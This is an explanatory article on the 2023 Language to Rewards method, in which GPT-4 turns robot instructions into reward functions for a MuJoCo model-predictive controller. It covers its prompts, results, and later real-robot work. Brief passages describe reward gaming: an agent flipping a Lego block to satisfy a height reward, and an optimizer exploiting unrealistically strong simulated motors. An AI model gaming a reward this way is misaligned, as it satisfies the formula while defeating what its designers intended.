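# Language to Rewards (2023): language models that write reward functions for robot skills

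## Why put a reward function between language and robot movement

Language to Rewards is a method for controlling robots with instructions in ordinary language. Twenty researchers at Google DeepMind built it. They first described it in June 2023 in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) and presented the final version at that year's Conference on Robot Learning in Atlanta. A large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, reads the instruction and writes a short program that specifies how to score the robot's behaviour. An optimizer then searches for the movements that score best.

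One test instruction for a simulated four-legged robot with twelve joints is "Make the robot stand upright on two back feet like a human." GPT-4's program for it is mostly a few target values: torso 0.65 metres above the ground and pitched up by 90 degrees, both front feet at 0.65 metres, and both back feet at zero. The program doesn't mention hips, knees or motors. The optimizer, working in a physics simulator, has to find joint commands that bring the robot to these targets and hold it there.

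Engineers call such a score a reward, and the formula that computes it a reward function. Most earlier systems went from the sentence to robot movement without using one. The case for using one depends partly on what reward functions can express and partly on what language models could not yet do in 2023.

### What a reward function does, and why it is hard to write

A reward function takes the robot's state (the position and speed of its body and joints, for instance) and its action, and returns one number. In the standard formalism, the Markov decision process, it sits beside a set of possible states, a set of possible actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a distribution over starting states. High numbers mark behaviour the engineer wants. The total over time is what matters, so the problem is to choose a sequence of actions that makes

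J = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_H, a_H) ]

as large as possible. Here R is the reward function, s and a are the state and action at each time step, H is how far ahead the sum runs, and E means the average over whatever is left to chance.

A controller that has a model of the robot's physics can use the reward function directly. It tries candidate action sequences in simulation, adds up the reward each would earn, and acts on the best one. Language to Rewards uses this technique, which is called model predictive control. Reinforcement learning is slower. It runs a policy, which is a function from states to actions, through many attempts and shifts it towards whatever earned more reward, so the engineer doesn't specify the movement with either method.

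The optimizer has access only to the formula, not to the intention behind it. DeepMind (2020) described an attempt to train an agent to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, with a reward that depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent instead flipped the red block over, which raises the bottom face and is much easier than stacking. DeepMind had collected around 60 similar cases by then.

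Rewarding only the finished task would close many of these loopholes. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward that exactly matches the real aim is often of this kind, giving 1 for success and 0 otherwise. But a robot that has never succeeded gets the same zero for a near miss as for a complete failure. So experts write denser rewards, which give partial credit along the way, and adjust them until something works. According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), all eight self-driving research teams that explained their process had done some version of this, tuning the weights or revising the terms of a linear formula by trial and error.

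Even experts make mistakes when they design rewards. In a controlled study, Booth and colleagues found that experts fitted their rewards too closely to the set-up in which they tested them. They also tended to judge each state and action on its own, although the algorithm maximizes the total reward over time. For example, small bonuses for every moment near the goal can add up to more than the reward for reaching it. The cycle of proposing a reward, training on it, watching the result and revising was still routine enough in October 2026 to appear in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), along with its joke name, "graduate student descent".

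### Steering a language model by its prompt

GPT-4 had no special training for writing rewards. A large language model learns from a vast body of text to continue a text piece by piece, and there are two common ways to adapt one to a new task. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes its internal weights. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The user gives the model a text containing the task description, the rules and perhaps some worked examples, and the model continues from there. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

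This is attractive for robotics because text is much easier to get than robot data. It also means that the prompt has to include whatever the model needs to be told about a particular robot. In the standing example, the 0.65 in GPT-4's program came from the prompt, where Yu and colleagues had written that the robot's torso is about 0.3 metres high when it stands on four feet and about 0.65 metres high when it stands upright on two.

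### The other routes open in 2023

The most direct way to turn a sentence into movement is to have the language model output joint commands. Yu and colleagues rejected this because such commands depend on the hardware and rarely occur in training text. Many web pages describe a dog standing on its hind legs, but hardly any list the twelve joint angles a particular robot would need to do it. In a small demonstration in their appendix, they gave GPT-4, as part of a comparison system, a function that sets a leg's joint angles, an explanation of every joint and four example poses, then asked it to make the robot stand on its hind legs. One of the answers kept the front legs at exactly the angles of the all-fours example and folded the hind knees.

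A model can instead be trained end to end to map instructions to actions. This works, but it takes a lot of robot data. Google's RT-2, also from 2023, needed 130,000 robot demonstrations on top of an existing vision-language model (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

Many robotics groups had therefore settled on having the language model pick from a library of primitive skills, ready-made commands such as "walk" or "close the hand", which other software carries out. The most flexible version was *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Its prompt contains hints, which are lines of code showing the available functions, and examples, each pairing an instruction with the program that fulfils it. Given a new instruction, the model writes a new program. Some of the functions report what the robot's cameras detect, and others move the robot. For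 "Move rightwards until you see the apple", the model writes a loop that sets a sideways velocity while the detector finds no apple. If the program calls a function that does not exist, the system prompts the model again to write it.

Because the output is ordinary code, it can include loops, conditions and arithmetic, and it can translate vague words into numbers. For example, "a bit to the right" became a shift of 0.1, whereas "toward the left" had become 0.3. In simulated tabletop tasks with instructions and objects absent from the prompt, the programs succeeded in 80 percent of multi-step trials and 62 percent of spatial-reasoning trials. A system trained on 30,000 demonstrations scored approximately zero on both.

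Liang and colleagues acknowledged that a program in *Code as Policies* can only use what the library's perception functions can describe and what its primitives can do. A robot with only "walk" and "turn" can combine them in endlessly many programs, but none will produce a somersault. Adding each new skill to the library takes an expert or a great deal of data. Four members of the Language to Rewards team had co-written *Code as Policies*, so they were partly criticizing their own earlier design. When they tested both designs on 17 tasks, the earlier one solved about half and Language to Rewards solved about 90 percent.

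Earlier work had also derived rewards from language. An early approach summarized in *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024) trained a model to predict whether a sequence of actions matched a verbal description, then used the predictions to give intermediate rewards. Later reward models of this kind got robots to push objects and open drawers. But these models need a considerable amount of language-labelled data, and each works only in the domain it was trained for.

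In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) replaced most of the labelled data with judgments from GPT-3. Their prompt has four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (given as examples or a short description), a text record of what the learning agent just did, and a question asking whether this met the objective. A small program converts the yes or no answer into a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent updates on that reward and tries again. The approach suits goals that people can recognize more easily than they can define. For example, there is no ready formula for a "versatile" negotiator, but a user can say which of a few negotiations qualify.

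In a negotiation game, GPT-3's labels matched the true objective 90 percent of the time when its prompt included three examples with explanations. A conventional model trained on the same three examples matched it 50 percent of the time, and would have needed hundreds more examples to equal GPT-3. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for agents trained on the true reward. These are good results for so little data, though the domains are all games and the reward has only two values.

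A controller that plans a robot's movements in real time computes the reward at every step of every candidate movement, which is far too often to call a language model each time. Even for their two simplest games, in which each episode lasts a single move, Kwon and colleagues collected GPT-3's answers in batches and reused them, citing limited resources. It therefore matters whether a language model outputs reward values or writes the code that computes them, a distinction drawn in the *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Language to Rewards takes the second approach. GPT-4 processes each instruction once, and the optimizer can then evaluate the resulting formula as often as needed.

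### The argument for rewards

Yu and colleagues reasoned that people instruct a robot by describing an outcome, such as "robot standing up", rather than a motor command, such as 15 newton-metres of torque at the hip. A reward function also describes an outcome, so they expected that turning an instruction into a reward would be a smaller step than turning it into an action, and easier for a model trained on human text.

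They also argue that rewards are modular. A reward is usually a sum of terms, such as one for torso height, one for pitch and one for each foot, and a user can add, remove or change one term without changing the others. After a follow-up instruction that the standing robot's front paws need not stay at any particular height, GPT-4 deleted the two front-foot targets and kept those for the torso and hind feet. In *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis*, a later post on Google's research blog, Yu and Xia (2023) add that rewards are interpretable and that existing optimization and learning methods can use them directly.

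Trained engineers overfit and misjudge their rewards, so it is unclear why a language model would do better. The 2023 system largely avoids this test because engineers defined the reward terms beforehand, and GPT-4 chose among them and filled in the numbers. Yu and Xia write that producing a correct reward function from scratch was still too hard for language models, and that users would have needed to understand the code to fix the mistakes.

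*Language to Rewards* is closer to *Code as Policies* than its framing suggests, because its menu of reward terms is also a library that an expert has to write for each type of robot. But unlike a primitive skill, which fixes a movement, a reward term fixes only a quantity to measure. The optimizer must find the movement, which may be one that nobody planned for. For example, the terms for torso pitch and foot height are generic, but a particular setting of them makes the robot stand on two legs. The system still cannot achieve a goal that none of the terms measures.

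The claim that language models cannot command robots directly was reasonable in June 2023 but has held up less well. By that September, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt a Robot to Walk with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 output twelve target joint positions ten times per simulated second, which made a simulated quadruped walk, even over uneven ground. GPT-4 needed a lot of help, because the prompt started with recordings from a working walking controller and the simulation had to pause for each answer. The gait was still worse than that of many purpose-trained controllers, and none of the other models they tried could make the robot walk. By late 2026, models needed less help, and the best general-purpose model in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) completed 61 of 100 episodes controlling a simulated humanoid. Speed remains a problem,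 however. Williams reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can specify exact gripper positions, pauses for seconds at a time between movements.

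## How an instruction becomes a reward function

For every instruction, GPT-4 fills in parts of the same formula. Yu and colleagues adapted it from MuJoCo MPC, the open-source control software that later searches for the movements:

R(s, a) = − Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ( rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ) )

s is the robot's state and a is its action. Each term in the sum covers one measurable quantity, such as the height of the torso.

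- rᵢ is the residual, the gap between the quantity and its target. It is zero when the robot is exactly on target.
- ψᵢ is the reward parameter, the target itself. If the torso is at height h, the residual is h − ψ, and GPT-4 can ask for a taller stance by raising ψ.
- nᵢ is the norm, which converts the residual into a penalty. The penalty is smallest when the residual is zero and never negative.
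- wᵢ is the weight, a number of zero or more that determines how much this penalty counts next to the others.

The minus sign turns the total penalty into a reward, so the best possible score is zero.

*Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MuJoCo MPC, writes the sum as a cost to minimize, without the minus sign. Three of its six authors later worked on Language to Rewards. The paper requires a norm that can be differentiated twice, because some of MuJoCo MPC's planning algorithms use the norm's slope and curvature to improve a movement. In the Language to Rewards experiments, the penalty is the square of the residual, so large errors dominate. A torso 0.4 metres below its target is penalized sixteen times as much as one 0.1 metres below.

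### What people fixed and what GPT-4 chose

For the quadruped, Yu and colleagues wrote eleven kinds of residual term. Eight describe the torso: its position on the floor, height, heading, pitch and roll, and its forward, sideways and turning speeds. The other three give the position of each foot. They gave each term a default weight to keep the terms at about the same magnitude. A robot lying on its back, for example, is off by π radians in roll. The square of that error is almost 10, and the roll weight of 0.1 reduces the penalty to about 1.

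GPT-4 chooses the targets, leaves out terms it doesn't need and decides how many seconds the plan should run. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-4 also chooses the weights. According to the main text, it adjusts them all, but according to the appendix, it can only set a weight to zero, which disables the term. The published prompts support the appendix, since none of the functions GPT-4 can call has an input for a weight. Engineers had therefore already decided how much torso height should count relative to pitch, the kind of trade-off that the self-driving teams in the previous section tuned by trial and error.

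Nearly all the targets are constants. Only a foot's target can change over time, by following a repeating wave that gives the robot its walking gait. GPT-4 sets the wave's size, frequency and timing. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not support time-varying rewards in general, so standing up and then sitting down would take two instructions.

### From instruction to description to code

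The Reward Translator, the language-model half of the system, uses GPT-4 twice, first to describe the movement in words and then to write the reward. Yu and colleagues found that a language model could write a reasonable reward directly for fairly simple tasks but often failed when a task needed more reasoning. They added the description step because the model was good at describing complex movements.

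The first prompt, the Motion Descriptor, is mostly a form with blanks. Some blanks take a number, such as the height of the torso (0.3 metres by default), and others take one of a few choices, such as north, south, east or west. The lines about individual feet are optional. Twelve rules follow the form. Several concern format, while others give the robot's height on four feet and on two, specify that a low-level controller will keep it balanced in any reasonable pose, and instruct GPT-4 to assume the robot can do anything. The prompt contains no worked examples.

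In the paper's walk-through of the two-legged standing instruction, the completed form has the torso and front-foot targets described earlier, but with heights of 0.7 metres instead of the 0.65 metres in the appendix's sampled programs. In their blog post, Yu and colleagues relate this step to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They add that users can interpret a description more easily than a reward function.

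The second prompt, the Reward Coder, turns the description into a program. It explains each function GPT-4 may call and gives one example answer and seven rules. In the example, the torso is 10 centimetres off the ground and slightly tilted, and two of the feet step at different rates. This isn't a recognizable skill. Yu and colleagues included it to show what an answer should look like without teaching any particular task.

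For the standing robot, the call `set_torso_rewards(height=0.7, pitch=np.deg2rad(90))` sets the torso's target height and pitch, converting the pitch from degrees to radians. Each foot then has its own call to set its target height, such as `set_feet_pos_rewards('front_left', height=0.7)`. The hind feet, which have a target height of zero, appear only at this stage.

The form also requires GPT-4 to specify details the user never mentioned. The robot must either go to a location or move at some speed, and either face a direction or turn. The sampled programs for standing therefore also hold the robot at the origin of the map, facing east.

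Yu and colleagues supplied the two standing heights in these programs, but GPT-4 supplied other numbers that were not in the prompt. In an example on their project page, it translated "Sit like a dog" into a torso height of 0.15 metres and a pitch of 45 degrees. When asked to head towards the sunset, it set the heading to west and the speed to half a metre per second, and timed the feet so that diagonal pairs move together, as in a trot.

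### The starting penalty of the standing robot

The calculation below uses the default weights to show how far the robot is from its goal, in reward terms, before it moves. It is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper. It assumes a level torso at 0.3 metres and all four feet on the ground, and it measures foot height from the ground.

| Term | Start | Target | Weight | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
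| Torso height | 0.3 m | 0.7 m | 1.0 | 1.0 × 0.4² = 0.16 |
| Torso pitch | 0 | 1.571 rad (90°) | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1.571² = 1.48 |
| Two front feet | 0 m | 0.7 m | 2.0 each | 2 × 2.0 × 0.7² = 1.96 |
| Total | | | | 3.60 |

The reward at the start is therefore −3.60. Terms already on target, such as roll and the height of the hind feet, add nothing.

Torso height accounts for less than 5 percent of the penalty, although a person might consider it the main point of standing up. More than half comes from the front feet, the part that GPT-4 dropped after the user's follow-up about the front paws. When the robot can't reach every target exactly, the weights determine which errors the optimizer accepts. If it could, they wouldn't matter, because only the pose that meets every target scores zero.

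### Seventeen simulated tasks

Yu and colleagues tested the system on two simulated robots. One was the quadruped, which has 12 joints. The other was an arm with a dexterous hand, which together have 27 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. The quadruped had nine tasks, including facing the sunrise, rolling over, spinning with two paws lifted and standing on two feet. The arm and hand had eight, including lifting two objects at once, flipping an object, turning on a faucet and opening a drawer. In the June 2023 version, Yu and colleagues list these 17 tasks. In the conference version, they list three more, for walking gaits, but still give the number of quadruped tasks as nine.

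GPT-4 wrote ten programs for each task, and the optimizer ran each one 50 times. Most of the arm's tasks had a measurable criterion for success. For example, a lifted object had to stay above 0.4 metres for one second.

*Language to Rewards* compares its system with two others. The first used the Reward Coder without the Motion Descriptor. The second was *Code as Policies* with a small library of primitive skills. These skills let the quadruped walk, turn to a heading or set the joint angles of a leg, and let the arm move its palm to a position and open or close its hand.

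Language to Rewards had a notably higher success rate on 11 of the 17 tasks and a comparable one on the other six. The headline figures, 90 percent of tasks against 50 percent for *Code as Policies*, come from these tests. *Code as Policies* did well when a primitive or an example in its prompt nearly matched the task, such as touching an object or sitting down. Its prompt already contained the joint angles for sitting, but its library had no command for turning a bowl over.

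The size of this gap depends on the available reward terms and primitives, and Yu and colleagues wrote both sets. A richer library of primitives would probably have narrowed it. Each of the eight arm tasks also closely matches something in the Motion Descriptor's form, which has lines for lifting an object to a height, rotating it, and opening a drawer or faucet. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 can choose and fill in the right terms when they exist, but much weaker evidence about instructions that need a term nobody has written.

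### Who picks the best program

Yu and colleagues also compared the systems by pass rate, the share of tasks a system solves when it writes N programs per task and the best one counts. If the pass rate stays flat as N grows, the first program is usually as good as any later one. The level at which the pass rate stops rising is the share of tasks the system can solve at all.

The measure comes from research on programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test OpenAI's Codex models, counting a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled programs passed its tests. If c out of n programs work, the chance that a random draw of k includes a working one is

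1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose that three of ten programs for a task work. A single program drawn at random then succeeds 30 percent of the time, but a draw of five contains a working program 92 percent of the time.

Picking the best program requires a way to judge success. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, one version of Codex solved 37.7 percent of problems with a single program each. With 100 programs per problem, it solved 77.5 percent when the researchers used the tests to choose the best one, and 44.5 percent when they chose the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. Most of the benefit of extra attempts therefore came from having the tests.

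In a simulator, a few lines of code can check whether an apple stayed above 0.4 metres. A person who asks a robot for a new trick has no such check and would have to watch the attempts and choose among them. For that person, the left end of the curve, where N is 1, is a better guide than the right end.

### Why the drawer stayed shut

With the Reward Coder alone, the robot often failed to open the drawer. The reward function included a reward for an open drawer but none for moving the hand to the handle.

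This reward correctly states what the user wanted. But like the all-or-nothing rewards in the previous section, it doesn't guide the optimizer, because all the candidate movements get the same score until the hand reaches the drawer. The full system added a second term for the distance between the palm and the handle, so the score improves as the hand gets closer. The published samples for the faucet task show the same difference.

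Yu and colleagues attribute such failures to tasks that require more reasoning. This explains them only in part, because the first line of the Motion Descriptor's form for the arm must name an object for the palm to move close to. So the engineers had already worked out that the hand must go somewhere, and GPT-4 only had to pick the handle from a list of eight.

In two samples for the standing task from the Reward Coder alone, GPT-4 set the torso height to 0.6 metres and the front feet to only 0.3 metres, and in one of them it kept the torso horizontal. But the robot's height on two legs appears only in the Motion Descriptor's prompt, so removing that step also removed a useful fact. The comparison shows that the first step helps, but not how much of the help comes from describing the movement before coding it and how much from the information in the form and its rules.

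### Removing the rules

The conference version adds an ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute. Yu and colleagues deleted every rule except one about output format from one prompt, then from the other, then from both. The full prompts did better than all three reduced versions.

Language to Rewards reports that the rules in the "Motion Controller" mattered more than those in the "Reward Translator". These labels are confusing, because the Motion Controller is the optimizing half of the system and has no prompt. The numbers of the rules that were kept match the Motion Descriptor and the Reward Coder, so it was almost certainly the Reward Coder's rules that mattered more. This is plausible, because a program that calls an invented function won't run, while a description that strays from the form may still be usable.

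The deleted rules mixed formatting instructions, advice and facts about the robot, so the experiment can't show which kind made the difference. It does show that GPT-4 needed carefully written instructions as well as a list of reward terms to match the full system.

### The objection that experts still do the work

In *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues cite Language to Rewards among several methods that use a language model to set up a control problem. They object that such methods need examples highly tuned by skilled engineers, which "defeats the purpose of using language to ease communication with robots".

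The point about examples hardly applies to Language to Rewards, whose Motion Descriptor has none and whose Reward Coder has one that only shows the format. The broader objection does apply, because experts wrote the residual terms, the weights, the form and the rules. Yu and colleagues name the form as a limitation, since someone has to write a new one by hand for each type of robot, and they suggest unifying or automating this work. But the work is done once per type of robot, not once per task, and the person giving instructions never has to deal with it. It would be more of a burden for a laboratory that keeps changing its robots than for a factory with a hundred identical arms.

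DEMONSTRATE replaces the expert's examples with demonstrations. A language model still splits a command into small steps, such as moving to a point 0.05 metres to the right of an object. A second model converts the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A small neural network maps the embedding to the weights of a cost function built from ready-made terms. The network learns this mapping by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from good behaviour to a cost function that would explain it. In Language to Rewards, the weights stay fixed and the language model sets the targets.

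In simulation, with 50 runs per task, DEMONSTRATE stacked four cubes in 88 percent of runs, built a pyramid in 80 percent and wiped a pan in 94 percent. NARRATE, an earlier system in which a language model writes the cost function from expert examples, scored 92, 76 and 62 percent on the same tasks. Rickenbach and colleagues did not test Language to Rewards, so it is unclear whether it would do better than DEMONSTRATE.

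Training used 20 demonstrations for each of 90 steps, or 1,800 in all. Rickenbach and colleagues intend people to provide these by guiding the robot, but for this proof of concept they used a controller that could already perform the steps. So far, then, much of the expert's work has shifted from writing the prompt to providing the data.

The system's developers acknowledge that it also generalizes less well to unfamiliar requests. Its demonstrations covered sideways movements of 4 to 12 centimetres. It opened a drawer by 5.8 centimetres when asked for 5, and by 8.9 when asked for 10. It did not attempt 15 because a built-in check showed that the step was too different from the demonstrations.

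## How the reward becomes movement, in simulation and on a real arm

GPT-4's program sets the targets, and the Motion Controller, the optimizing half of Language to Rewards, has to find the joint commands that meet them. Yu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning could also do this, but it would normally need new training for each reward. They used MuJoCo MPC to run model predictive control, which can start on a new reward immediately.

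### One cycle of planning

The controller repeats four steps for as long as the robot is moving:

1. It reads the robot's current state and copies it into the simulator.
2. Starting from the previous plan, it simulates the near future and looks for a sequence of actions that earns more reward.
3. The robot carries out the action that is due now and discards the rest of the plan as soon as a newer one arrives.
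4. The robot's state has now changed, so the cycle starts again.

MuJoCo MPC makes only one round of improvements to its plan per update. More rounds would give a better plan, but the robot would have moved by the time they finished, so the plan would be out of date. Frequent replanning also corrects errors, since each new plan starts from where the robot actually is.

The plans are short. In *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, a later paper on real quadrupeds, Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025) planned 0.35 seconds ahead. GPT-4's programs run for two seconds by default, long enough for many such plans.

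A short plan can miss a reward that comes just after it ends. The planner can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change to the plan lowers the score although a large change would raise it. For example, a robot that has to crouch before it can jump first loses reward for torso height. This is another reason the drawer task needed a term for moving the palm to the handle, which increases the reward within the first fraction of a second.

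### Two planners for two robots

For the quadruped, Yu and colleagues used a planner called iLQG, short for iterative linear-quadratic-Gaussian. It works out how a small change in each action would affect the reward. Zhang and colleagues describe a close relative, iLQR, which first simulates the current plan and then measures slopes. To get a slope, it nudges one quantity by a tiny amount ε, simulates the time step again and compares the results:

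f′(x) ≈ ( f(x + ε) − f(x) ) / ε

Here f is the simulated time step and x is the quantity nudged. Near the current plan, the planner then treats the physics as linear and the penalty as quadratic. That simplified problem has an exact solution, which the planner finds by working backwards from the last time step. The result is a rule for each moment of the plan:

u = ū + αk + K(x − x̄)

- ū is the action in the old plan.
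- k is the suggested improvement, and α is how much of it to apply.
- x̄ is the state the plan expected, and x is the state the robot is really in.
- K converts the gap between them into a correction, so the robot can react to a stumble before the next plan is ready.

Estimating the slopes takes a lot of computation. A quadruped with 12 joints has 36 numbers in its state: a position and a speed for each joint and for each of the six ways its body can move. Adding the 12 actions makes 48 extra simulations per time step, one for each number. The plans of Zhang and colleagues have 35 time steps, so by this count each update takes 1,680 extra simulations. Liang and Rakita (2025), in *Robust and Efficient MuJoCo-based Model Predictive Control via Web of Affine Spaces*, identify this step as a key bottleneck and report up to double the speed with a way of estimating the slopes that needs less computation.

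Predictive Sampling planned the simulated hand's movements without using gradients. It stores the plan as a smooth curve defined by a few points, generates random variations, simulates each one and keeps the best. Howell and colleagues included it mainly for teaching and found it surprisingly competitive with established planners.

Yu and colleagues based the choice on an observation by Howell and colleagues that planners like iLQG give smoother and more accurate actions, while Predictive Sampling copes better with abrupt changes in the reward. Handling objects involves many such changes. If the hand is a centimetre above an apple, nudging a finger doesn't move the apple. The slope of the apple's height is therefore zero for every joint, which gives iLQG no information that gripping would help. A larger random movement, of the kind Predictive Sampling tries, might touch the apple and reveal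 that gripping would help.

Walking also involves contact, but the reward can specify when each foot should touch the ground, as the repeating wave in Language to Rewards does. Zhang and colleagues write that iLQR works very well with such a schedule but has trouble finding useful contacts on its own. They also report that an earlier sampling planner handled stable gaits but failed to make a quadruped walk on two legs, where small errors quickly grow into a fall.

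The division is only a rule of thumb. On the tasks Liang and Rakita tested, their faster version of the slope-based approach was more efficient and more reliable than MuJoCo MPC's sampling planners.

### Right reward, unreliable movement

Yu and colleagues ran each of GPT-4's programs 50 times, which helps to distinguish failures of the reward from failures of the controller. If a program succeeds in 30 runs and fails in 20, its reward is evidently good enough to produce the movement, and the controller is the likely source of the failures. If it fails all 50 times, either could be the cause.

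For most tasks, the controller succeeded almost every time when the reward was right. Results varied more for standing on two feet and setting a banana upright, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the more dynamic motion or more precise handling these tasks require. These results came from a simulation, where the planner could predict the future with a model of the same simulated robot, which is a closer match than any model of a real robot.

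### Correcting the robot while it moves

Because the controller replans many times a second, a new reward takes effect almost immediately. A person can watch the robot, say what is wrong and see the correction without waiting for training. Yu and colleagues demonstrated this with two dialogues of four instructions each.

In the first, a user teaches the simulated quadruped to moonwalk. The user gives the two instructions already described, for standing up and freeing the front paws, and then asks for a moonwalk. After seeing the result, the user explains that a moonwalking robot goes backwards while its feet swing "as if they are moving forward", and tells GPT-4 to correct its answer. The table gives the main targets in GPT-4's four programs.

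| | 1. Stand up | 2. Free the front paws | 3. Moonwalk | 4. Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso pose | 0.65 m high, pitched up 90° | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Torso movement | stay in place | stay in place | backwards at 0.2 m/s | backwards at 0.5 m/s |
| Front feet | 0.65 m high | no target | no target | no target |
| Hind feet | on the ground | on the ground | step in turn, swinging backwards | step in turn, swinging forwards |

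In GPT-4's third program, the robot already moved backwards, but its feet swung backwards too, as in an ordinary backward walk. GPT-4 changed only three numbers for the fourth program. It flipped the sign of the swing for each hind foot, and it raised the speed because the user also asks for 0.5 metres per second in the appendix's version of the dialogue.

The user had to know what a moonwalk is and notice the mistake, but didn't need to read code. However, the correction is worded much like the Motion Descriptor's form, which has a blank for whether each foot moves "as if it's walking" forward or back. Someone who had never seen the form might have described a moonwalk as gliding, and the form has no blank for that. Because the system's developers gave the demonstration, it doesn't show how well other people would manage. Researchers later studied that question with non-experts.

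In the second dialogue, the arm and hand put an apple in a drawer:

- For "Open the drawer", GPT-4 rewarded a palm close to the handle and an open drawer.
- For putting the apple inside while keeping the drawer open, it rewarded a palm close to the apple, an apple close to the drawer's centre and an open drawer.
- For releasing the apple and moving the hand away, it rewarded only a palm close to its rest position.
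- For "Now close the drawer", it rewarded a palm close to the handle and a closed drawer.

Every program starts by resetting the reward, which deletes all earlier terms. In the second program, GPT-4 put the open-drawer term back because the user had asked for the drawer to stay open. In the third, it had to drop the term that drew the palm to the apple, or the hand would not have let go. But it also left out the terms for keeping the drawer open and the apple inside, so the reward would not have changed if the retreating hand had pushed the drawer shut or knocked the apple out.

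The demonstration still worked because a drawer and an apple tend to stay in place. But a requirement such as "keep the bowl level" would lapse at the next instruction unless GPT-4 restated it. In the moonwalk dialogue, GPT-4 also reset the reward each time but restated the targets for the torso. The resets in the apple dialogue may come from the prompt, whose single example starts with a reset and a comment that this is a new task. GPT-4 copied that comment into all four programs, including those that continued the previous task.

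### The moonwalk and the motors

The moonwalk depended on a flaw in the simulation. Google DeepMind explains in the released code's README that the team used an older model of the robot with "unrealistically strong actuators" (the motors that drive its joints). The robot can't moonwalk with the model in the released version.

The dialogue is still evidence that GPT-4 can revise a reward when a user corrects it, but no longer that the robot could perform the resulting movement. As its prompt instructs, GPT-4 assumes that the robot can do anything, so only the simulator limits what the system attempts. An optimizer will use any strength the simulated motors have, much as the Lego-stacking agent used a gap in its reward.

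The README mentions only the moonwalk, so it is unclear whether the flaw also affected the quadruped's results in the 17-task comparison. Standing on two feet is the most doubtful result because the moonwalk starts from that pose. Yu and colleagues tested the quadruped only in simulation, so they could not compare its behavior with that of a physical robot.

### From the simulator to a real arm

Yu and colleagues tested a version of the system on a real robot, an arm with a gripper on a mobile base. The controller plans in a simulated copy of the scene, which the robot has to build from what its cameras detect.

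F-VLM, a vision model that finds objects from a written name, first marks the object in the camera image. The system then collects the measured 3D points in the marked area and discards outliers that are probably background. It fits a rectangle around the remaining points as seen from above, then uses their lowest and highest heights to turn the rectangle into a box. The box gives the object's position in the simulation. The robot locates the table with an AprilTag, a printed square marker whose position and angle a camera can measure. MuJoCo MPC plans the motion in the simulation, and the real arm follows the planned trajectory.

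MuJoCo MPC sometimes found movements that were too fast and dexterous for real hardware. Yu and colleagues therefore wrote an extra residual term by hand, which penalizes:

- gripper speeds above 0.3 and joint speeds above 0.7, presumably in metres and radians per second
- movement of the object, with a small weight
- a difference in speed between the gripper and an object within 0.1 metres, to discourage juggling the object in the hand
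- a gripper that is closed when far from the object or open when near it.

For "Lift the apple", the program contains a term for the distance between the gripper and the apple, a target height of 0.5 metres for the apple, and a call to an extra term that limits speed. This call takes no inputs, so the language model can't change the limits.

The first three penalties keep the movement slow and steady. The fourth encourages a particular way of grasping, in which the robot arrives with an open gripper and then closes it. Yu and colleagues say this improves the transfer of grasping to the real robot. But it is the kind of built-in skill that reward functions were supposed to make unnecessary, and it would hinder a task that required pushing something with a closed gripper.

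Yu and colleagues tested three tasks on the real arm, with ten attempts each. The robot picked up an apple in seven attempts, picked up a Rubik's cube in seven and opened the middle drawer in eight. These success rates are rough because there were so few attempts. For seven successes out of ten, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 93 percent. The team doesn't break down the failures, which could have come from the vision system, the simulation or the grasp.

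The paper's abstract highlights a different skill, non-prehensile pushing, which means moving an object without gripping it. The team demonstrated it on the real arm but reported no success rate. Pushing would have been the more interesting test, because an engineer could put common skills like picking things up and opening drawers in a library of primitives. The real-arm results also include no comparison with *Code as Policies*, so they show that the approach can work outside a simulator but not that it works better.

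### Real legged robots since 2023

Zhang and colleagues, three of whom work at Google DeepMind, have since used MuJoCo MPC with iLQR to control two types of real Unitree quadruped and a full-sized Unitree humanoid. One quadruped walked on its hind legs and got into a handstand. This makes the two-legged standing in Language to Rewards more believable, though the robot and the reward were different.

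The controller updated its plan about 50 times a second and used the feedback rule K to correct the robot about 300 times a second. The simulated feet slipped, which led to jerky commands. To stop the slipping, the researchers changed a contact setting, and this doubled the quadruped's computing time from about 10 to 20 milliseconds per update. The robots couldn't leave the laboratory because they relied on a motion-capture system, a set of external cameras that track markers on the body.

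In *Leaning Over to Reach Far-Away Objects*, Devaraj, Xie and Correll (2026) controlled a humanoid without motion capture. The robot braces one arm on a table, leans over and reaches with the other. A laptop replanned 34 times a second, each time simulating 20 random variations of a one-second plan. The robot reached its target in 89 percent of 54 trials, and in 81 percent it also returned to standing. It still needed AprilTags, because without them its estimate of its own position drifted by about 27 centimetres a minute.

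In both projects, engineers designed the reward terms, including all 39 in the humanoid's reward. The results are therefore evidence that the Motion Controller half of Language to Rewards can work on real legged robots, but only for rewards that people wrote and tuned.

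## What the work shows about language models as authors of rewards

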